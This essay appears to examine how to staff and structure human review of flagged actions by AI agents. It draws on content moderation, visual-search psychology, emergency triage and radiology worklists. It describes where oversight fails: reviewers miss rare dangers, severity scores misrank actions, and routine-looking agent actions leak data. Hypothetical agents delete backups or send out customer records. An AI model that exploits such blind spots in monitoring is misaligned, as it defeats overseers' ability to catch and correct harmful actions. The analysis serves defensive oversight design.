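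Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. The share of removals that were wrong seems to have fallen less. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) found that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct worldwide. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This suggests Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it removed fewer posts, though the early figures cover only the United States and the later ones are worldwide.

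Meta also estimates how often people see content that breaks its rules. The estimates stayed roughly level for most kinds of content, but not for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Estimated share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
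| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

The estimate roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta accepts that its effort to reduce mistakes caused some of the early increase, including a further rise in the second quarter of 2025. It is unclear how much of the rest came from the policy, because Meta changed how it measures such content and the news may have become more violent. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall at the end of 2025 to changes in automated detection, which suggests that the filters made a difference.

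Fortune (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, objected to waiting for users to report content about self-harm, bullying and harassment. Such content can involve grave harm to one person even if a company ranks it below terrorism. Meta made an exception for teenagers and kept hiding bullying from them without waiting for a report. An organisation that stops looking at its lowest tier of violations likewise needs to be confident that they are minor.

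Waiting for reports would work even less well for AI agents. People know when they have seen a violent post, but a company may not discover that an agent shortened its backup retention period until it needs a deleted backup. Software would have to examine the minor violations that nobody can report.

Meta has since given software more of this work. In early 2025 it was using language models to take posts out of human review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules, which freed reviewers for posts more likely to be violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a broader plan in which AI enforces the rules at scale and people keep the most consequential decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and referrals to the police. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems found more than twice as many violations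 as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta ran these tests itself and chose which areas to publicise, but the results are still a reason to doubt that human reviewers are always more accurate.

### The effect on the catch rate

Suppose the invented company has software examine all 1,000 daily flags, close 900 and pass 100 to reviewers. If the software wrongly closes 17% of the flags for dangerous actions, the same as auto mode's miss rate in March, 83% of those flags reach a reviewer, compared with the 90% that reviewers open in the queue sorted by severity. The arrangement therefore improves on the sorted queue only if reviewers use the extra time to recognise more of the dangerous actions they see.

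| Arrangement | Flags opened each day | Dangerous flags opened | Recognised | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue sorted by severity | 400 | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Software can close any flag | 100 | 83% | 80% | 60% |
| Software can close any flag, and reviewers improve | 100 | 83% | 90% | 67% |
| Software can't close the 80 most severe flags | 100 to 180 | 95% | 80% | 68% |

In the last row, people open all of the 80 most severe flags, which include 70% of the dangerous ones. The software's errors can affect only the other 30%, so the catch rate rises even if reviewers don't improve. Reviewers also open fewer than half as many flags as before. This is the main arithmetical reason to automate only the review of minor violations.

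The company could start more cautiously by letting software close only the 600 flags that its reviewers never reach. The catch rate would stay at 65% because nobody opens those flags now, and the software might find a few that deserve a person's attention.

Automated review helps much more if minor flags dull reviewers' attention. If alert fatigue had cut recognition in the sorted queue to 50%, the catch rate there would be about 40%. Letting software close 900 flags would raise the catch rate to 60% if the lighter load restored recognition to 80%.

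### Checking what the software passes

The main objection is that no person sees what the automated reviewer passes. Flags also go unread in an overloaded shared queue, but more or less at random. Software tends to repeat a mistake in every similar case, as when a severity score misjudges every one-line edit. A fault can also affect all of the software's decisions at once. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake.

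Supporters of automated review usually argue that people can still check a random sample of its decisions. Meta estimates the accuracy of its removals by having people label samples of them. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta also uses labelled samples to estimate how often people see harmful content, and these can reveal violations that its systems missed. A team reviewing AI agents needs to sample both blocked and allowed actions, because checking only the blocked ones would reveal the software's false alarms but not its misses.

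The sample is a useful check only if the people labelling it judge each case for themselves. In March 2026, Meta said it was starting to use AI to help measure how much violating content people see. That may make the measurements cheaper and more consistent, but a model that tends to make the same mistakes as the automated reviewer would fail to catch them. People who don't know what the software decided should label at least some of the sample.

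Sampling works best for common mistakes with small consequences. If the software wrongly closes 5% of flags about file access, a reviewer who checks 100 of them will probably find about five and can correct the rule before much harm is done. Rare dangers are much harder to find this way. In the version where software can't close the most severe flags, it still closes about one dangerous flag every ten days. A reviewer who checked 20 randomly chosen closed flags a day would find a dangerous flag less than once a year, probably long after the damage was done.

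## Do frequent minor flags make reviewers miss rare dangerous ones?

Automating the review of minor flags helps most if reading them makes people worse at spotting dangerous ones. An experiment with a coding agent suggests that people can recognise far fewer dangers than the 50% assumed in the earlier alert-fatigue example, but it doesn't show how much minor violations contribute to the misses.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

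In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. In an environment set up for the study, they answered an AI agent's requests for permission. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

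Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

That decline looks like alert fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have refused it, only 36 more than did, and the other 874 would still have approved it. Some may have been used to clicking "yes" in their ordinary work, and none was risking their own project. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 requests, and people who get through requests quickly may have been less careful from the start.

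The results also suggest that people catch few of the commands that software misses. Auto mode let through 116 of the same commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. If these testers had checked everything auto mode approved, the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943.

The experiment is more informative than the gap between users' 97% approval of permission requests and 61% approval of plans, because the researchers knew the right answer. It still doesn't test a mixed review queue. Most of the requests that testers saw were harmless, so the right response was nearly always to approve. A mixed queue also contains real but minor violations. Finding those might keep reviewers alert, or reviewers might learn to assume that violations are never serious. Psychologists have studied something closer to this mixture in people searching pictures for weapons and tumours.

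### The prevalence effect

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

The prevalence effect differs from alert fatigue. Someone who reviews only 20 flags a day won't be worn out by them, but if they haven't seen a dangerous one for a year, they may stop expecting any. Halving the number of flags would ease fatigue, but if dangerous and harmless flags fell in proportion, the same share of the remaining flags would be dangerous.

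Professionals also miss rare targets. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers in breast screening when about 1% of cases contained cancer, but found the same cancers in a laboratory test where half did. Prevalence wasn't the only difference, since the screening was real clinical work, though clinicians presumably had more reason to be careful with real patients. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect fake identity cards when these were rare.

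Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a study in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Banned objects were plentiful in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners spotted a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the fourth set came late.

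People could miss more rare targets for two reasons. They might become worse at telling a target from a harmless object, an ability that psychologists call sensitivity. Or they might demand stronger evidence before they report a target, which psychologists describe as a higher criterion. Researchers can separate the two by looking at false alarms as well as misses:

sensitivity = z(share of targets found) − z(share of false alarms)

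criterion = −½ × [z(share of targets found) + z(share of false alarms)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If people are only demanding more evidence, misses rise, false alarms fall, and sensitivity stays the same.

Fleck and Mitroff had young adults search pictures of toys, birds, clothing and food for a tool, and varied how many of the pictures contained one. The table gives the average results for ten participants, with sensitivity and criterion calculated from those averages.

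| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled, but sensitivity didn't change. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, but had no consistent effect on their ability to recognise one. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true effect may be smaller than the published average, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Caruso and colleagues couldn't obtain the necessary data for more than half of the eligible results, and few studies tested prevalence below 1%, where agent review would usually fall.

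If the same is true of agents' actions, a reviewer who misses a rare data leak may still be able to recognise one. Training that reviewer to identify leaks would then help less than changing how often they expect to see one.

Feedback affects those expectations. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect when people were told after every answer whether they were right, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of agents may seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies could overstate the effect on them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people apply a category more broadly as examples of it become rarer. A reviewer who did this would start to treat borderline commands as dangerous, which would waste time but not let dangerous commands through. Studies of visual search without feedback have not reliably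 found this reversal.

### Answers people can take back

Some people see a rare target but still answer that there isn't one. They get used to pressing the "no target" key during a long run of pictures without a target, and may press it before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff tested this by giving another ten participants a key that reversed their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, after corrections |
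|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, close to the first group's 31%. Participants in the second group then fixed most of those misses by changing their answers, and almost all of their changes were to report tools they had overlooked.

Misses in the second group still rose from 4% to 10%, so Fleck and Mitroff went too far in concluding that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. The rise could be due to chance, but a real effect could easily go undetected in such a small group. Other attempts to slow people down have been less successful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a forced delay before each answer failed to eliminate the effect.

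A review system could easily include a correction key, though. It could hold each approved command for ten seconds and let the reviewer withdraw the approval. This would suit people who approve commands in quick succession, as Anthropic's testers did. It would help the invented company's ten reviewers less, because each opens 40 flags in an eight-hour day and has about 12 minutes per flag. Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per picture, but reviewers with 12 minutes are unlikely to miss much by pressing a key too soon.

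### Common and rare threats in one search

Airport screeners find many more forgotten water bottles than bombs, so their work resembles reviewing a queue that mixes minor violations with catastrophic ones. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied how well people find common and rare items using Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 kinds of banned item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 rarest kinds, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

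*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs's paper on a game in which players search for contraband, reports that each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered its detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Players missed most of the rarest items even though there was plenty of common contraband to find. But the game had no version with only the rare items, so the data can't show whether the common ones made players worse at finding them. Players also faced no real consequences for missing a bomb.

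Dangerous actions make up 0.2% of the invented company's flags, and any particular kind of danger is rarer still. In the separate channel for the 80 most severe flags each day, about 1.4 are dangerous, or nearly 1.8%. If reviewers respond to frequency even somewhat as the game's players did, there is reason to expect them to recognise dangerous actions better in that channel, in addition to any benefit from specialised knowledge.

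*The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2010) reports a controlled test of how people search for both common and rare threats. The 18 participants, all students with no experience of X-ray images, looked for metal weapons (guns and knives) and homemade bombs. Each image contained 12 separate objects, and half of the images included one threat.

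Every participant did three kinds of search, for metal weapons only, for bombs only, and for both. Each kind covered 160 pictures per session, and the researchers analysed three sessions after a practice one. In the searches for both threats, one group of six people saw metal weapons in 45% of pictures and bombs in 5%, a second group of six saw the reverse, and a third group of six saw each threat in 25%.

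People were slower and less accurate when looking for both metal weapons and bombs than when looking for just one. Their average sensitivity was 1.8 for both, compared with 2.4 for metal weapons alone and 2.2 for bombs alone. For someone equally prone to misses and false alarms, this would mean missing about 18% of threats when looking for both, compared with 12% for metal weapons alone and 14% for bombs alone. Both effects persisted in the last session, and neither depended detectably on how common each threat was.

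Rarity had a less consistent effect. People missed more metal weapons when these appeared in 5% of pictures rather than 45%. For bombs, the difference in misses was not statistically significant. Godwin and colleagues also divided response time by accuracy, to capture people who had become both slower and less accurate. On this measure, rarity worsened performance for both threats. They suggest that untrained people found bombs hard to recognise, which made the results more variable. The groups were also very small, and each person saw the rarer threat only 24 times across the three sessions.

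When participants searched for only one kind of threat, it appeared in half of the pictures. No participant searched only for a rare threat, as a reviewer who sees only potentially catastrophic flags would. The experiment therefore shows that searching for two kinds of threat is harder than searching for one. It doesn't show whether a rare threat is easier to find alone or alongside a common one, which is more relevant to review queues.

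The cost probably also depends on how different the two targets are. In X-ray images, guns and knives both appear blue, while bombs appear orange, so people can look for guns and knives almost as one kind of object. In an eye-tracking study, people looking for blue and orange threats together spent more of their time on irrelevant green objects, according to the University of Southampton's *Why our brains make mistakes when looking for weapons* (2015). Tamaryn Menneer, one of the researchers, suggested replacing one screener who looks for both with two specialists, one for each kind of threat.

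Some minor and catastrophic actions by agents look alike. Deleting a scratch folder and deleting a customer database may use the same command, so a reviewer can check for both by asking what the command deletes. Badly formatted notes and leaked passwords have little in common, so a reviewer checking for both has to look for two unrelated things at once. If a company mixes minor and catastrophic flags in one queue, its reviewers will probably miss fewer violations when the flags are of related kinds.

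### More to find, but less of it dangerous

Minor violations have two opposite effects on what a reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer opens 100 flags, of which one is dangerous, 30 are minor violations and 69 are false alarms. The table compares these 100 flags with the 70 left if another team takes the minor violations.

| | Mixed queue | Minor violations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Flags opened | 100 | 70 |
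| Flags with any violation | 31% | 1.4% |
| Violations that are dangerous | 3% | 100% |
| Flags that are dangerous | 1% | 1.4% |

In the mixed queue, the reviewer finds a violation in nearly a third of flags, which gives them a reason to keep looking. But 30 of the 31 violations are minor, so they may come to expect the next one to be minor too. Without the minor violations, anything the reviewer finds is dangerous, but they find almost nothing, and people become reluctant to report a target when targets are that rare.

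An experiment by Becker and colleagues comes close to comparing these effects. Participants looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. In the ordinary block, each target appeared in 10% of the 150 displays. In the other block, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the original 150. In one version, all the extra displays contained the same target, say a T, and the computer circled it after the participant had answered.

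The extra displays doubled the share of displays containing a target from 20% to 40%, and reduced Os from half of all targets to less than a fifth. The 67 participants in this version became better at finding Ts in the original displays, but not Os. They did slightly worse on Os, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

If Ts are like minor violations and Os like dangerous ones, more frequent minor violations did not help people notice the dangerous ones, but did no clear harm either. Becker and colleagues cite other two-target studies in which detection of each target depended on how often that target appeared, not on how often targets appeared overall. Even the rarer target appeared in 7.5% of displays, so the result may not hold for a danger that appears once in a thousand flags.

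A further experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 participants to find out why the benefit was so selective. This time 80% of the extra displays contained one type of target and 20% the other. People looked first at objects shaped like the more common target, such as Ls when the extra displays mostly contained Ts, but they did not examine more objects before giving up.

This evidence weakens the idea that minor violations keep reviewers alert to catastrophic ones. But in the example, removing the minor violations raises the share of dangerous flags only from 1% to 1.4%. Removing the 69 false alarms instead would raise it to 3.2%. If only the frequency of the dangerous flags matters, a company may gain more from a monitor that raises fewer false alarms than from moving minor violations to another queue.

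Managers can also use rewards to change what reviewers prioritise. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a larger reward for the rarer target reduced the prevalence effect. In that experiment a target of some kind appeared in half of the trials, and the researchers caution that very rare targets may require much larger rewards. A team that counts every confirmed violation equally in its performance figures rewards reviewers mainly for finding minor ones.

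### Stopping after the first discovery

A minor violation can also make a reviewer miss a dangerous action in the same flagged session. Suppose an agent breaks a file-naming rule near the top of a long session log, and 300 lines later it sends customer records to an outside address. A reviewer might note the first violation, mark the session as minor and close it without noticing the second.

Radiologists call this kind of mistake satisfaction of search. Finding one abnormality makes people more likely to miss another in the same image. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Satisfaction of search* by hiding semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Some faces were easy to see and others faint. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per photograph to find every face.

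| Participants | Faint face found when alone | Faint face found beside an obvious one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 members of the public | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

The faint faces were identical in both conditions, so the obvious face must have caused the difference. This was partly because people stopped searching too soon. Members of the public who missed a faint face searched for 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had already found an obvious one. Those who generally searched longer after finding a first face also found more of the faint ones.

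*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence for two reasons, besides stopping early, that people miss a second target after finding one. First, they tend to look for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage search, people missed more second targets when these were unlike the first. Second, keeping the first target in mind takes up some of their attention. People missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen after they found it.

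These results complicate the earlier case for grouping an agent's flags by session or folder. Grouping helps a reviewer connect small events, but it also puts obvious minor violations next to less obvious dangerous ones. The study with the disappearing target suggests that software could record the minor violations first and collapse them, so that the reviewer reads the rest of the log without them but can still open them if they seem relevant. The review form could also have the reviewer name the most serious action in the session, so that finding just any violation doesn't complete the task.

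### From X-rays to written commands

Someone checking an agent's action usually reads text and decides whether the user would have wanted it, which is very different from spotting a T among Ls. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists tasks that show the prevalence effect, including searches of letters, baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road scenes. None of the listed tasks involves reading logs or commands.

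Results about where people look are the least likely to apply to short commands. A reviewer sees all of a one-line flag, and the hard part is understanding what the command would do. These results are more relevant to a log of several thousand lines, which a reviewer has to skim. Even then, the reviewer can search the log for words such as "delete" or "upload", whereas an airport screener can't search a suitcase that way.

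The higher criterion for reporting rare targets seems more general, because it also affects people who compare faces or classify blood cells, tasks that involve judging a single item more than searching. But the effect may not be large in every profession. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image, and cite a laboratory study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. The later evidence from breast screening suggests that prevalence does have an effect, so a slower pace may reduce the problem without removing it.

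Anthropic's experiment is the closest test that uses agents' commands, and its low refusal rate makes it hard to argue that rarity doesn't cause misses when people review text. But every tester saw mostly harmless requests. Without a group that saw dangerous commands more often, or one that saw real minor violations, we can't tell how much of the low rate was due to rarity and how much to the difficulty of the task or the testers' lack of interest in the outcome.

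The same design could be used to test the effect of mixing. Before the dangerous command, one group would see only harmless requests, a second would also see some minor violations, and a third would see occasional dangerous commands. With about 350 people in each group, roughly the number Anthropic hired in total, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a halving of the 13.6% refusal rate. Dedicated reviewers would be better participants than testers because they have more time for each flag and are responsible for the result.

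Until someone runs such a test, we can reasonably expect long runs of harmless flags to make reviewers miss dangerous actions more often, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence about real minor violations is weaker. They probably don't help reviewers notice dangerous actions, and they may make them harder to notice when the two look very different or appear in the same log.

### Raising prevalence with seeded tests

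Seeded tests, introduced earlier as a way to measure recognition, may also improve it, because they show reviewers dangerous flags more often. At airports, software already projects an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately afterwards that it was a test. Godwin and colleagues recommended using this system to show screeners more of the rare threats.

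In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, adding extra displays with known targets raised detection in the real displays from 68.0% to 75.6%. The extra displays helped even when they were identical in appearance to the real ones and participants received no feedback, which suggests that they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Feedback still improved accuracy overall, and without it people did not improve at finding the target that appeared in fewer of the extra displays. A reviewer who misses a test item and is never told has no reason to think that dangerous items are more common.

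Together with Caruso and colleagues' findings on feedback, this suggests telling reviewers immediately when they miss a seeded test, but not praising them each time they correctly dismiss a harmless flag. Such praise would mostly remind them that there is nothing to find.

Suppose the invented company adds 20 seeded tests a day to its sorted queue, and reviewers open them in place of the 20 least severe flags they would have opened. Dangerous flags, real and seeded, then make up more than 5% of the 400 they open, up from less than 0.5%. If the skipped flags include 1% of all real dangerous flags, the share of real dangerous flags that reviewers open falls from 90% to 89%. To catch as many as before, reviewers only need to recognize 81% of the real dangerous flags they open, up from 80%.

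The tests have to resemble the dangers the company is worried about. In the experiment with Ts and Os, people improved only on targets that appeared in the extra displays. If a company seeds its queue with database deletions, its reviewers might get better at catching those but no better at catching data leaks. Becker and colleagues think varied examples of weapons might help people notice weapons in general, but nobody has shown this yet, and catastrophic actions by agents may be at least as varied as weapons.

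The tests must also look real, because screeners who learn to recognise fakes will score well without getting better at finding real bombs. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examined how often projected threat images contain artificial-looking details, and reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. A seeded command could be just as easy to recognise as a fake, for instance if it names a server that the company doesn't have.

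Evidence that the method works outside the laboratory is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using the projection system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging, but the performance data are classified. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each image. A company might therefore do as well by giving its most severe flags to a second reviewer, although each of those flags would then need two reviews, while 20 seeded tests take up only a twentieth of the day's reviews.

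## How often is severity misjudged?

Assigning a second reviewer to the flags rated most severe helps only if those flags include the dangerous actions. Sorted queues, separate channels and automated review of minor violations all depend on judging an action's severity before a person has fully examined it. Emergency departments make a similar judgement about every patient on arrival, and their records later show who was seriously ill.

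### Five million emergency visits

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index. Nurses rely on vital signs and their own judgement to assign each patient a level, from 1 for the most critically ill to 5 for those who need the least care.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) measured how often nurses at 21 hospitals in northern California chose the wrong triage level between 2016 and 2020. It compared each patient's level with the care they later received. For example, a level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if staff later had to use a ventilator or certain critical drugs, and as overtriaged if the patient needed fewer than two kinds of resource, such as blood tests, scans or injected drugs. Emergency doctors and nurses agreed on the definitions, and software applied them to 5,315,176 visits. Clinicians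 then checked 200 random records without seeing the software's answers, and agreed with the software on 96% of the records.

Nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, placing 3.3% of patients too low and 28.9% too high. The 3.3% is low only because most patients aren't critically ill. Although nurses placed patients too high almost nine times as often as too low, they put just 65.9% of those who needed life-saving or other critical treatment in the top two levels.

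A review team's own figures could mislead it in the same way. The invented company's severity score ranks one dangerous flag too low every five days. These misranked flags are only 0.02% of all flags but 10% of the dangerous ones. If the score did no better than the nurses, reviewers would open 66% of the dangerous flags and the catch rate would fall from 65% to 47%.

The comparison is hard on the nurses, who had to decide quickly and without later test results. Some patients also got worse after triage. The study doesn't cover the newer version of the index, which has been available to the hospitals since 2023.

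Some of the errors followed patterns, however. Undertriage was three times as common at some hospitals as at others. The risk was 30% higher for patients who took insulin or another common type of diabetes drug, and 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients. A hospital can act on patterns like these, for instance by having its software alert the nurse when a patient takes diabetes drugs. An organisation that runs agents could likewise compare its scoring errors by type of action, system and team.

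### What undertriage costs

Placing a patient too low harms them only if it delays their care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 patients from the same hospitals who had one of three emergencies. The table gives the typical time from arrival until staff ordered a key test or drug, adjusted for differences between patients.

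| Condition | Order | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | Scan | 12.8 minutes | 15.2 minutes |
| Bleeding around the brain | Blood-pressure drug | 85.0 minutes | 118.3 minutes |
| Tear in the aorta | Scan | 37.2 minutes | 46.1 minutes |
| Tear in the aorta | Beta blocker | 30.7 minutes | 48.3 minutes |
| Severe heart attack | Electrocardiogram | Under 5 minutes | Under 5 minutes |

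The researchers acknowledge that the extra 2.4 minutes before a brain scan may not matter to patients. But undertriaged patients with a torn aorta also spent about an hour longer in the emergency department before leaving for definitive treatment, and each hour adds to their risk of dying.

Heart attack patients had no such delay, although nurses had given 16% of them a middle triage level. Under a protocol at all 21 departments, the triage nurse arranges a rapid electrocardiogram for patients who may be having a heart attack. The test reveals the danger within minutes, so the triage level matters much less.

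Companies could protect against some scoring errors in the same way, by running a quick automatic check on certain actions, whatever their severity score. For example, software could confirm that a recent backup exists before any deletion. This wouldn't help with dangers that nobody had thought to check for.

### Triage with AI

Software may be able to judge severity better than nurses. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies of models that predict which adults will deteriorate or need critical care. Given one patient who would and one who wouldn't, the models rated the first as higher risk about 87% of the time. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, AI beat conventional triage on this measure by 6.5 to 12 percentage points.

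A hospital still has to decide how high a score must be before a patient moves up. Ashour and colleagues projected that AI could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Three or four more false alarms for each additional critical case caught would be a good trade for most emergency departments. But the projections depend on assumed thresholds, and few of the models had been tested at other hospitals.

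Error rates also depend on what researchers count as an error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found undertriage rates between 2% and 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate counted only cases with potential for harm. An organisation comparing two monitors would need to apply the same definition to both.

### When a missed scan goes to the back of the queue

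Many radiology departments read scans in the order they arrive. Some now use AI that looks for urgent conditions and moves suspicious scans to the front. If the AI misses an urgent scan, that scan falls back in the queue as suspicious scans that arrive later move ahead of it.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) modelled this mathematically in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. In their model, a radiologist reads all the waiting scans that the AI classifies as suspicious before any that it classifies as normal. Urgent patients benefit most when the department is busy and short of staff.

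Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, extended the model to several conditions. Their formulas imply a simple rule for one radiologist who finishes each scan before starting another:

average wait of a missed scan = average wait in arrival order ÷ (1 − share of the radiologist's time spent on scans that the AI moved up)

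If the scans that the AI flags as urgent take up 20% of the radiologist's time, an urgent scan that the AI misses waits 25% longer than it would have in arrival order. If flagged scans take up half, it waits twice as long. Each false alarm therefore makes the missed scans wait longer.

The rule applies only if the radiologist eventually reads everything. The invented company's reviewers leave 600 flags unopened every day, so they never review a dangerous flag that was scored too low.

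*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays using records from a hospital in Hamburg. An AI ranked the scans by the urgency of what it found, with a collapsed lung at the top. The table shows how long patients with a collapsed lung waited for a report.

| Reading order | Collapsed lungs missed by the AI | Average wait | Longest wait |
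|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI set to raise few false alarms | 18% | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI set to miss few cases | 5% | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| AI set to raise few false alarms, with a maximum wait | 18% | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |
| AI that makes no mistakes | 0% | 30 minutes | 320 minutes |

The AI more than halved the average wait but made the longest one almost five hours longer. Setting it to miss fewer cases didn't shorten the longest wait. That setting raised false alarms for collapsed lungs from 5% to 20%, so the few cases it still missed had more scans ahead of them. But the longest wait is a single case among tens of thousands, so the difference between the two settings could be due to chance.

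Under the maximum-wait rule, any scan that had been in the queue too long moved to the front. This cut the longest wait by more than three hours and added only three minutes to the average. The rule works because it doesn't depend on the AI recognising its mistake.

An AI that works as intended can also delay an urgent scan, since most of these products look for only one condition. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a moderately busy department using AI that detects blocked brain arteries but not bleeding beneath the skull. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery, patients with bleeding waited up to 15 minutes longer. With more false alarms, that delay grew to about 50 minutes, and patients with a blocked artery saved less time. Similarly, a monitor that scores deletions and data leaks well could delay review of a fraudulent payment that it can't recognise.

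### Reordering in real hospitals

Evidence from working hospitals confirms that reordering can save time. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies, in which AI that reordered the list cut the time to a report by 43.7%, while AI that only displayed a notification cut it by 7.6%. This supports the earlier argument that a severity label does little unless it changes the order of work. However, in one study cited by *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, the average time to report a flagged brain scan fell from 674 to 70 minutes for outpatients but did not change significantly for emergency patients.

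In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in arrival order, then read them again at least four weeks later with AI that triaged the scans and drafted the reports. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical scans, and from 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. The drafts reduced the time spent on each scan. Reordering can't account for most of the improvement, because it speeds up some scans by delaying others, but it probably explains why critical scans took 86% as long as normal ones in the first session and only 47% as long in the second.

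Wrong labels also slow reviewers down. In a study included in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, radiologists took about a minute longer to read brain scans that the AI had wrongly flagged or in which it had missed a haemorrhage.

### An ordinary action with a dangerous history

An agent's action may contain no evidence of danger because the danger comes from something that happened earlier, whereas a chest X-ray contains the evidence of a collapsed lung.

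*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares marketing campaigns for an online shop. Its last step, synchronising a draft with an outside marketing platform, is routine. This is harmless if the draft contains only approved text, but it leaks confidential information if the agent earlier copied the company's cost prices into the draft.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but earlier events make it a policy violation in one and harmless in the other. In some pairs, separate facts become sensitive once the agent combines them. In others, the agent has the wrong recipient, lacks an approval, or has drifted from the user's task.

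A language model then judged each final action under two conditions. When it saw only the action and the company's policies, it detected 9 of the 100 violations. When it also saw the earlier steps and relevant records, such as approvals, and had to work out the current situation from them, it detected 96. It wrongly objected to about 6% of the harmless twins. Four other models detected 7% to 13% of violations without the earlier steps and records, and 88% to 97% with them.

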